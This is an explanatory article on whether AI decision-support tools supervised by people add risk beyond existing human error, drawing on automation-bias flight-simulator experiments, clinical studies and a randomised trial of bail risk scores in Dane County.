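# Do AI decision-support tools with a human in the loop add risk beyond existing error?

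## What it means for a supervised AI tool to add risk

An AI decision-support tool is software that advises a person on a case and leaves the decision to that person. Radiologists use such tools when reading scans, judges see computed risk scores before deciding on bail, and child-welfare workers see similar scores when choosing which reports to investigate. When a person must make or approve every decision, there is a *human in the loop*. Many laws and institutions treat this as a safeguard, on the assumption that the person can catch the software's mistakes.

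At a skin clinic, a program analyses a photograph of a patient's mole and classifies the mole as probably benign or suspicious. A dermatologist examines the mole, reads the program's result and decides whether to take a biopsy, a tissue sample for the laboratory. Some of these decisions will be wrong, but the same dermatologist would also have made mistakes without the program, so a count of wrong decisions is not enough to show that the program adds risk. That requires a comparison with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same patient if the program had been absent or had advised differently. The program's *net effect* is the error or harm with it minus the error or harm without it. Some AI companies apply the same idea to whole models and call it "marginal risk". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the extent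 to which a model counterfactually increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

### Three systems, and the trouble with the tool's own accuracy

The clinic has three systems to measure: the dermatologist alone, the dermatologist with the program, and the program alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) provides formal statistical methods for comparing them. Comparing the first two shows whether the program adds risk. The performance of the program alone is relevant to a different decision, whether to remove the dermatologist.

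The program's own accuracy is usually the easiest figure to get, since measuring it takes a set of labelled photographs and no people, but it is a poor guide to how well people will do with the program's help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people did two tasks with an AI that was 73% accurate on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it every time. In classifying pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either managed separately. Nobody could have predicted both results from the AI's accuracy alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors guess that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice.

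The gap between how well a tool performs alone and how well people perform with it can be much larger. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to work out what might be wrong in written medical scenarios and what to do about it. Some had a chatbot to consult, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. Given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, so the chatbots' accuracy on their own brought no benefit to the people using them. The transcripts suggest that information was lost in both directions. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out some of the necessary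 information. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their answers. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and newer ones may well question users better, so the gap has probably changed.

### Two views of supervision

Defenders of supervised tools point out that people already err often. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors affect about 5% of outpatients, or some 12 million American adults a year. On this view, the tool adds information that the person is free to ignore. If a dermatologist notices that the tool's advice about a mole is bad, no harm is done, and if she misses it, the mole was presumably a hard case that she might have gotten wrong anyway. A supervised tool would then, at worst, pass on errors that people were already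 making.

Institutions have relied on this argument. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) collects examples. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania expected "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" from its child-welfare score because its workers would use their own discretion, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing so long as judges kept their discretion. The average experimental result also favors the defenders. Across the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect.

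Critics answer that the tool changes how the person judges. A dermatologist who has just read "probably benign" may look at the mole for less time, or look for reasons to agree. Either makes the second look less independent, and so less valuable. Suppose the program misjudges 10% of moles and the dermatologist, looking unaided, also misjudges 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on only 1% of moles, and when just one is wrong, they disagree and someone can investigate. If the dermatologist leans on the program, the share on which both are wrong rises from 1% towards 10%, while the paperwork still shows that a human approved each decision. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call this a paradox, because advice leaves people the final say but can erode their ability to exercise it well.

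*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) provides direct evidence of such erosion. On a set of cases where the AI's output was inaccurate, clinicians diagnosed 63% correctly alone and 53% correctly with the AI. A tool that only passed on existing errors would have left their accuracy at 63%.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a mathematical model in which both views have a place. Write H for what the person knows and A for the tool's output. The value v of any piece of information is the reduction in expected loss that it would bring if someone used it perfectly. What the tool can offer this particular person is then

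v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H),

the value of having both minus the value of what the person had already. This quantity can never be negative, because a perfect reasoner can always disregard A. (It also has no fixed relation to v(A), the tool's value on its own; the ratio of the two can be any number from zero upwards.) Real people are not perfect reasoners, so the model subtracts a "behavioural penalty" for misuse of the advice:

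actual benefit = v(A | H) − behavioural penalty.

The tool makes decisions worse exactly when the penalty is the larger term. Amin and his co-authors analyse one source of penalty, which they call correlation neglect. For example, a doctor and a program read the same blood test, and the doctor treats the program's verdict as separate evidence. The more the two sources overlap, the more the doctor double-counts. With little overlap, even a weak tool helps. With moderate overlap, a weak tool does harm and a strong one helps. With heavy overlap, in their model, advising the person is never the best choice. As the tool improves, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the tool alone.

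In these terms, defenders claim that the penalty is close to zero, and critics claim that it is often large. Finding out who is right requires measuring the penalty case by case, because the model doesn't determine its size.

### A thousand moles

In an invented example, the clinic sees 1,000 patients, and the dermatologist working alone decides 100 cases wrongly, so the *baseline error* is 10%. Baseline error includes the kind of mistake as well as the rate. With the program, the same dermatologist would have decided the same cases as follows.

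| | Right with the program | Wrong with the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Wrong without it | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The 50 decisions that go from wrong to right are *corrected errors*. The 30 that go from right to wrong are *introduced errors*. The 50 that are wrong either way are *inherited errors*, the only kind the defenders' argument allows for. The total is 100 − 50 + 30 = 80 wrong decisions, a net reduction of 20.

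So the program is good on balance, but 30 people suffer harm they would otherwise have escaped, and they are not the same people as the 50 who gain. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) uses the term "counterfactual harm" for cases in which a person would have decided correctly alone but decides wrongly with the tool, and connects it with the medical rule "first, do no harm". Whether helping 50 people justifies harming 30 others is a moral question that the net benefit does not settle, and it seems reasonable to want to know how many people are harmed before answering it.

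A change in total errors doesn't show how many new errors a tool introduced. If errors fell from 100 to 80, the tool could have introduced anywhere from 0 to 80. It might have corrected 20 errors and added none, or corrected all 100 and added 80. A small net change is especially hard to interpret. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), 227 radiologists were on average only 0.52 percentage points more accurate with AI than without, or about five fewer errors per thousand. That could mean five corrections and no new errors, or 55 corrections and 50 new errors.

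A randomised trial gives the net effect but not how many cases belong in each cell of the table, because the same person can't judge a case for the first time both with and without the tool. Straitouri and colleagues prove that filling in the table requires some assumption. They study tools that narrow the possible answers to a shortlist from which the person must choose. If shortening a list that still contains the right answer never makes anyone worse at finding it, the harm is the share of cases that people get right alone but whose right answer is missing from the list. No experiment can verify that assumption. Using data from two studies of human participants, they found a trade-off between average accuracy and this kind of harm, so a designer who tunes only for accuracy may unknowingly accept more errors caused by the tool.

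Experimenters usually get around this problem by having participants answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found this design in 20 of them. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, and the eight resulting combinations separate introduced errors from corrected ones, which accuracy and agreement rates cannot do. But when the first answer and the advice already agree, the design can't show whether the person relied on the tool, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. People who have committed to an answer may also defend it more stubbornly than people who see the advice first, as a busy clinician often would, so the design could understate the tool's influence.

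With that caution, Berger and colleagues provide real figures to compare with the invented table, averaged over ten datasets that range from skin cancer to fake videos. In 21% of cases the AI was right and the person's own judgement was wrong, and people switched to the correct answer 34% of the time. In 13% of cases the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their own answer 80% of the time. Per 1,000 cases, that is about 71 errors corrected and 26 introduced, a ratio more favorable to the tool than the one in the invented table. But in about 139 other cases people still answered wrongly after seeing correct advice, so ignoring good advice accounted for far more errors in these data than following bad advice.

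Berger's team also tested a way of keeping the human check independent. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. This beat AI advice by 4.45 percentage points overall but required a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases. It was also worse than advice at stopping the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tie-breaker agreed with the AI more than half the time. People and software find many of the same cases hard, so the 1% in the critics' arithmetic is too optimistic even when nobody has seen any advice.

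### How people misuse advice

One term for the behaviour behind these numbers is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a tool's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists identified it in flight-simulator experiments. For example, a doctor stops opening the drug reference because the prescribing software usually gives a warning. Effort seems to play a part. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

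*Over-reliance* is accepting the tool's output when it is wrong, for example when the dermatologist agrees with the program that a melanoma is benign. *Under-reliance* is rejecting the output when it is right, for example when the program marks the melanoma as suspicious and the dermatologist sends the patient home.

Wrong advice can do damage in two ways. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, as when an alert wrongly flags a safe drug and the doctor withholds it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when no alert appears and the doctor prescribes a dangerous dose. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues produced both kinds of error in a laboratory experiment (*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 2017). They gave 120 medical students nine simulated patients each, and every patient's list of drugs to prescribe contained one order that was clearly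 dangerous for that patient. The software gave no alerts for three patients, flagged the dangerous order for another three, and for the remaining three missed the dangerous order and flagged a safe drug instead.

With no alerts, students missed the dangerous order 49% of the time. Correct alerts cut that to 8%, and misleading ones raised it to 78%. Students also withheld the safe drug in 64% of the scenarios with a false alert. Prescribing errors of all kinds fell by 58.8% with correct alerts and rose by 86.6% with incorrect ones. Errors rose even though the researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in reference.

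Those two percentages imply that the software would have to be right for about 60% of patients before it did more good than harm, if students behaved the same way however often it was right. Most real alert systems are presumably right more often than that about the dangers they cover. But assuming constant behavior favors the software, since people may check a highly reliable system less, and then each of its rare failures does more harm.

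Over-reliance differs from introduced error, though writers on the subject often conflate the two. Raees and Papangelis show that one of the two most common ways of scoring experiments counts people as over-reliant if they were wrong to begin with, received wrong advice and stayed wrong. In such a case, the patient would have fared no differently without the tool. The clinicians who got 53% of cases right with inaccurate AI output were wrong on 47 cases in 100, compared with 37 in 100 without AI. The AI's output must have introduced at least 10 of those 47 errors, but possibly no more than 10.

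### What belongs in the baseline

So far we have compared the program with one dermatologist working alone, which may be the wrong baseline. Suppose a second doctor used to review every decision and caught 40 of the 100 mistakes, so that 60 reached patients. The clinic buys the program and ends the second review to pay for it, and now 80 mistakes reach patients. The program prevents 20 errors compared with the lone dermatologist but adds 20 compared with the process it replaced. A fair baseline therefore includes every later check that the tool displaces, and it makes sense to count errors where they reach the patient. The large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening that Sánchez describes used such a baseline, comparing AI-supported reading with standard double reading of each mammogram. Comparing it with a single reader would have overstated the software's benefit.

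Counting errors also treats them as equally serious, which they rarely are. A needless biopsy causes some discomfort and worry, but a missed melanoma can be fatal. Suppose the dermatologist's 100 unaided errors are 90 needless biopsies and 10 missed cancers, and the 80 errors with the program are 65 needless biopsies and 15 missed cancers. If one missed cancer is as bad as w needless biopsies, the program does more harm than good when 65 + 15w exceeds 90 + 10w. This happens when w is greater than 5, and few patients would set w as low as 5.

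A tool can also raise the total number of errors and still improve the process. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2022) considers a rule under which the clinic biopsies a mole if either the doctor or the machine suspects cancer. Such a rule can replace a few catastrophic mistakes with a larger number of minor ones. How much each kind of error should count depends on the task. A needless breast biopsy is more invasive, painful and expensive than shaving off a mole, so the same rule would be harder to defend for mammograms.

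Finally, a tool that saves time changes how many decisions people make. Suppose the program doubles the clinic's caseload to 2,000 patients a year at the same 8% error rate. The clinic now makes 160 wrong decisions a year, where the unaided dermatologist made 100. This is a *throughput effect*, a change in total harm that comes from making more or faster decisions, even at an unchanged error rate. Whether the change is for the worse depends on what would have happened to the extra 1,000 patients. If another dermatologist would have seen them unaided and made 100 mistakes, the baseline is 200 and the program has prevented 40. If nobody would have seen them, every cancer among them would have gone undiagnosed, and finding most of those cancers may outweigh the 80 additional wrong decisions.

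But deciding more cases can also harm people. If an office that investigates benefit fraud doubled its decisions in the same way, it would review 1,000 claims that would otherwise have gone through unreviewed. Some of the 80 wrong decisions would let a fraudulent claim through, as would have happened without a review. The others would accuse honest people who would have been left alone.

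## Flight-simulator experiments that identified automation bias

Airlines and regulators automated cockpits partly because investigators attributed so many accidents to human error. In the 1990s, American psychologists began to test whether the new equipment was removing those errors or replacing them with others. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some people a computerised aid for a simulated flight and had others read the instruments themselves.

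### Eighty students and a monitoring aid

Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, the group's final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates, one at a time, used NASA software that imitates the monitoring work of flying an airliner. They focused mostly on using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. Meanwhile, they had to press a red or blue button whenever their aircraft passed a red or blue waypoint on a map, and another button whenever a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who didn't look in time missed the event. Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes, with 100 events in all.

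Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel on the screen that announced events and recommended what to do. It was right on 88 events. On six it displayed nothing, and on another six it displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate, so anyone who checked those instruments could have caught the aid's mistakes.

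Students using the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students using it followed these 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The table shows Skitka's averages as errors per student.

| What the aid did | Events | Errors without the aid | Errors with the aid |
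|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 16.2 | 5.0 |
| Displayed nothing | 6 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | about 0 | 3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 16.3 | 11.3 |

(The "about 0" follows from the totals. With no false instruction on the screen, there was little to get wrong.)

Over the whole session, the students with the aid did better than those without it (bottom row), because the aid prevented about 11 errors per student where it worked and introduced about six where it failed. In the abstract of the 1999 article, Skitka and colleagues state that participants without automation out-performed those with it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

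The rows were scored differently: any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing an unannounced event, while an ordinary event required the correct response. That probably explains some of the gap between the unaided students' 3% error rate on unannounced events and their 18% on ordinary ones. But it can't explain the gap between the two groups on unannounced events, 3% versus 41%, because the lenient rule applied to both.

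If unaided students miss 3% of the unannounced events, inherited errors can account for at most 3 points of the aided group's 41% miss rate, so at least 38 points must be introduced errors. In this task, then, a supervised tool added errors beyond those people were already making.

On these figures, a correct announcement prevented about 0.13 errors and a failure added about 0.5. The aid would therefore do net harm if it failed on more than about 20% of events, and it failed on 12%. Like the break-even figure for prescribing alerts, this one assumes that checking stays constant. It also treats a missed waypoint and a missed gauge warning as equally serious.

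### The false engine fire

Professional pilots had already made mistakes similar to those of the students, who were working for course credit and might not have cared very much. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the traditional dials. In one scenario, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the crew-alerting display falsely reported an engine fire on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further evidence it would be safer to leave the engine running.

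When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. A pilot asked whether he had checked the other instruments might well have sincerely but mistakenly said yes. This is a problem for any form of oversight that relies on people's own accounts of their decisions.

The study shows how readily pilots accepted a false alarm, but it has no comparison with unaided pilots, since nobody would have suspected a fire without the message. It also doesn't measure the display's benefit in a real fire, when it may alert a crew sooner than they would have noticed alone. Aviation Today mentions a separate experiment in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment.

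A better comparison comes from an experiment with professional pilots by Sarter and Schroeder (2001). *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises the results. The pilots had to respond to ice forming on the wings or the tail, with or without an automated aid. Accurate advice considerably increased the number of correct responses. Inaccurate advice pushed performance below the unaided level, mainly because pilots followed it even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The drop was larger when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was. The student experiment also found a gain from good advice and a loss from bad advice.

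### Why people stopped checking

The usual explanation is that checking a gauge takes attention, and while the aid keeps being right, each check turns out to have been unnecessary, so people check less often. Gradually they come to respond to the aid's messages instead of the gauge, and to assume that nothing is wrong when its panel is blank. They then miss events the aid doesn't announce, and don't notice when its instructions are wrong because they haven't looked for contrary evidence. Sharing the work may make this worse. People tend to try less hard in groups, and Aviation Today describes the same "social loafing" when the other member of the team is a computer.

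The students' questionnaires support part of this. Those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they did not think it was infallible. The aid announced 94% of events, and the students' average guess was 81%. They believed that it missed almost one event in five and still failed to watch for the ones it missed. Lower estimates of its reliability did go with fewer errors. (Skitka's text has this the other way round, but the correlations in the same report point towards more errors among those who trusted the aid more.)

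Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments up to that point and proposed an account based on attention. They found that people monitor automation poorly when they are doing several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one. This affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not fix it. On this account, the aided students neglected the gauges because the joystick required continuous attention and the automated aid was already monitoring the gauges, not because the students were especially lazy. However, the aided students were no better with the joystick than the unaided ones, as they should have been if their attention had gone there.

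It also matters whether people who follow bad advice didn't look at the evidence or looked and dismissed it. Skitka tried to find out which by using written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing, and read how reliable each source was. They generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Because the students weighed the evidence sensibly when they were shown it, Skitka concluded that participants in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the evidence they had.

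Manzey and colleagues later reached a different answer by recording what people looked at. They had 56 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule and diagnose its faults, 14 of them unaided and 42 with one of three automated aids. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students identified that fault correctly. Of the 42 aided students, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had explicitly warned them to check. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so a log of opened screens would have recorded a complete check. They had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the mistake, and the researchers describe some of this as "looking-but-not-seeing".

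The experiment also comes closest to replicating the 1999 result, with an unaided group and a harder task. On the other faults, the aid raised accuracy from about 91% to nearly 100%. The same calculation again gives a break-even failure rate of about 20%, whereas this aid failed once in 19 faults.

Some of the commission errors may have little to do with computers. In the simulator, the aid's wrong instructions typically called for an action when the gauges implied that none was needed. Skitka varied which source called for action in further scenarios, including one about a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. Students tended to side with whichever source recommended a shutdown. Pilots facing a possible engine fire may likewise have felt that acting was safer than waiting. The aid would still have introduced the error, because the pilots were reacting to its false message, but a false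 alarm from a simple bell might have had the same effect.

### Accountability, training and a second crew member

Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable they held pilots for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this correlation afterwards, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. It gives little reason to expect that an organisation can produce the same care by writing someone's name next to a decision.

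In the most thorough test of remedies, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also published in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*, 144 students flew the simulator with the aid, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. Pairs missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions about as often as individuals did. Both members of a pair saw the aid's messages, however, so they were not independent reviewers, and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through while helping to monitor. In the arrangement Berger's team tested, by contrast, the second person never saw the AI's answer.

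The researchers also told some students that they must verify every instruction, and for half of all participants they added the word "Verify" to each one. Neither reminder significantly reduced errors of either kind. A lesson on automation bias, which explained both types of error and how to avoid them, did help. Students who had it followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after the ordinary training. That is still more than 40%, and the lesson did not reduce omission errors, probably because a displayed instruction can remind a trained person to check it, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid misses something.

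Seeing an aid fail may work better than warnings. Manzey and colleagues report that, in their group's earlier experiments, people who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue, however, that training and new procedures don't address all the reasons people miss things, and that the term "over-reliance" can mislead organisations about those reasons.

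### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had argued years earlier that the job itself was at fault. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, where a computer controls the equipment and an operator watches for problems. Designers automate such work because they consider the operator unreliable, but then rely on the same operator to notice when the automation fails.

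People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Vigilance studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring a written log doesn't solve the problem either, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when the computer uses more information and makes decisions faster than a person can. The person can't check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

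When the operator has to take over, something unusual has probably happened, and the job requires more skill than normal. But the operator has had less practice than before and may not know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. In *Ironies of Automation* (2017), Strauch, who had retired from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, judged that these problems were still unresolved more than three decades later.

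The argument applies less directly to a tool that advises on every case, because a dermatologist who examines each mole is doing more than watching a display where little happens. It applies better where software flags a few cases and the person looks closely only at those. Active checking can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer.

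### Applying the results outside the simulator

The twelve staged failures came about once every six minutes, far more often than real ones would. If failures were rarer, there would be fewer occasions for an introduced error, but operators might also check less. Multiplying the 41% or the 65% by an actual system's failure rate therefore can't give a real accident rate.

The simulator also gave the unaided students an unusual advantage, because their instruments were always right and they could read them at a glance. Doctors and judges have no equivalent, and can examine all the evidence and still be wrong. This means a tool has more errors to correct, and the errors it introduces are harder to identify.

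None of these experiments counted the accidents that cockpit automation has prevented. Skitka acknowledges that automated aids are generally accurate and that aircraft fly safely because of this accuracy. Measuring automation's net effect on safety would require comparing accident rates for similar flights with and without it, including the accidents that tired or distracted crews would have had without it.

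## A randomised trial of risk scores in bail hearings

People in the flight simulator could check the aid against a gauge, but a judge setting bail has to wait weeks or months to learn whether someone returns to court. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a computed risk score in about half of their bail hearings and decided the rest without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed this trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, whose final journal version appeared in 2025. The method they devised would also work for many other supervised tools.

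### The hearing and the score

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chooses between two kinds of release. A *signature bond* lets the arrested person leave without depositing any money, while *cash bail* requires them to deposit a set amount with the court first. Wisconsin has no bail bondsmen to put up the money. The officials who decide are court commissioners, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, but the research papers call them judges. Their choice doesn't fully determine who goes free. Some people pay their bail and leave, and some with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

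The score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts in more than 25 US states use. Scientists funded by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, developed it from past records, according to the *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report* by Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab, which ran the trial. The PSA is a points system, and anyone could work out a score by hand from a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history. It doesn't use race or gender.

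Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for a nonviolent offence while another charge against him is pending. He has one misdemeanor conviction and missed one court date last year. For the risk of missing court, he gets one point for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed date. The total of four puts him at level 4 of 6. For the risk of a new crime, he gets three points for the pending charge, one for the conviction, one for the missed date and two for being under 23. The total of seven puts him at level 5 of 6. A yes-or-no flag for violent crime stays off. A fixed formula then combines these three results with local considerations, such as the county's resources, to produce a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

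Imai, a co-author of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, concedes in his lecture slides on the paper that the "PSA is not an AI". But the judge is in the same position as the dermatologist with the mole program, and she has information that the score lacks. She reads a police officer's account of the arrest, and a defence lawyer may tell her about the person's job and family.

In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff numbered cases in order of arrival and calculated a risk score for each one. The case number determined whether the judge received the score, which made the assignment essentially random.

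PBS Wisconsin reported on one hearing in which the score seems to have decided the outcome. The defendant had three pending misdemeanor cases, one involving an attack on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defence for a signature bond. The official in charge said it was a close call and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond.

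### How far judges followed the recommendation

Staff calculated the score for every case, so the researchers could compare the recommendation with the judge's decision even where the judge had not seen the recommendation. The table covers 1,891 cases.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
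| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases (the last two rows) when they had not seen it, and in about 24.5% when they had. The difference is 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The score influenced judges, but far less than the cockpit aid influenced the students who followed 65% of its wrong instructions. In most of the remaining disagreements, the judge was more lenient than the recommendation.

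Judges imposed cash bail about as often with the score (25.6% of cases) as without it (25.2%), but the score affected who had to pay. When the recommendation was cash bail, judges imposed it in 52% of cases if they saw the recommendation and 43% if they didn't. When the recommendation was a signature bond, they imposed cash bail in 11% of cases if they saw the recommendation and 15% if they didn't.

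None of this shows whether the decisions got better, which depends on how often the score was right when it changed the judge's mind.

### Errors that leave no record

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. In a *wrong release*, she gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime. In a *needless bail*, she demands cash from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Court records eventually reveal wrong releases but can't reveal needless bails, because nobody finds out how a person on cash bail would have behaved without it.

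This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. The records showed whether borrowers repaid the loans that officers had approved. If the officers had refused an application that the software would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. So he could check the software when it was stricter than the officers but not when it was more generous.

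Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the Dane County researchers can compare needless bails between the two groups of hearings, as well as the judges' other mistakes. The researchers can't find the number of needless bails in either group, but they can find the difference between the groups, which is enough to tell whether the score helped.

Take missed court dates as the outcome, and divide the hearings in each group into shares:

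- M is the share in which the judge gives a signature bond and the person misses court (wrong releases).
- G is the share in which the judge gives a signature bond and the person attends.
- B is the share in which the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have attended anyway (needless bails).

Write 0 for hearings without the score and 1 for hearings with it. Everyone who would attend on a signature bond falls under either G or B. Random assignment makes the proportion of such people the same in both groups, apart from chance, so

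G₀ + B₀ = G₁ + B₁,

and therefore

B₁ − B₀ = G₀ − G₁.

Needless bails rise by exactly as much as successful releases fall, and court records show the successful releases. (The journal version prints this step with a sign reversed, but the theorem that follows is correct.) If one needless bail is ℓ times as bad as one wrong release, the total cost of errors in a group is M + ℓB. The effect of showing the score is

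(M₁ − M₀) + ℓ(G₀ − G₁),

and every term can be counted.

An invented example with 1,000 hearings in each group shows how the formula works. The last two rows are based on different guesses about how many of the 1,000 defendants would have attended on a signature bond.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, missed court | 150 | 145 |
| Released, attended | 600 | 595 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |
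| Needless bails, if 700 would have attended | 100 | 105 |
| Needless bails, if 800 would have attended | 200 | 205 |

With the score, judges release 740 people instead of 750, and five fewer people miss court. Five fewer people are also released and attend, so there are five more needless bails. The guess about the other people's behaviour changes the total number of errors from 250 to 350 per group, but the difference between the groups stays at zero. If a needless bail is worse than a missed court date, the score in this example does harm on balance, although it would appear to help if only missed court dates were counted.

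D'Amour points out that analysts who already track the rate of release and the rate of wrong release need little else to use the formula. It can be rearranged as (1 + ℓ) times the change in wrong releases, minus ℓ times the change in releases. In the example, where ℓ is 1, this gives 2 × (−5) − (−10) = 0.

The result assumes that assignment was random, or at least random among cases that look alike on paper, and that every type of case had some chance of landing in either group. It also assumes that the score affected the person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if a judge told someone what the score recommended and this changed how the person behaved. Judges did sometimes mention the recommendation aloud, as in the hearing that PBS Wisconsin described. The last assumption is that showing the score in one hearing did not affect decisions in others.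 The proof does not require judges to be consistent or researchers to know everything the judges knew.

### The effect of showing the score

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in judges' decisions. This held for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and for men, women, white and non-white arrestees separately. They also found no significant evidence that seeing the recommendation helped judges override it in the right cases, a benefit that defenders of supervised tools would hope for.

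The paper shows its estimates only as graphs, but a simple version can be calculated from counts in Imai's slides. The table shows the change in errors when judges had the score, in percentage points of all cases, with both kinds of error counted equally. The last column is a 95% interval, roughly the range of true effects that are plausible given the data.

| Outcome | Wrong releases | Needless bails | All errors | 95% interval for all errors |
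|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −6.6 to +8.1 |
| New crime | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 | −9.0 to +5.5 |
| New violent crime | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 | −3.0 to +7.0 |

(The slides record more misconduct than the published paper does, for example new crimes in 28% of cases instead of 25%, perhaps because they use an earlier version of the data. The published estimates also adjust for the characteristics of each case, which may make them more precise.)

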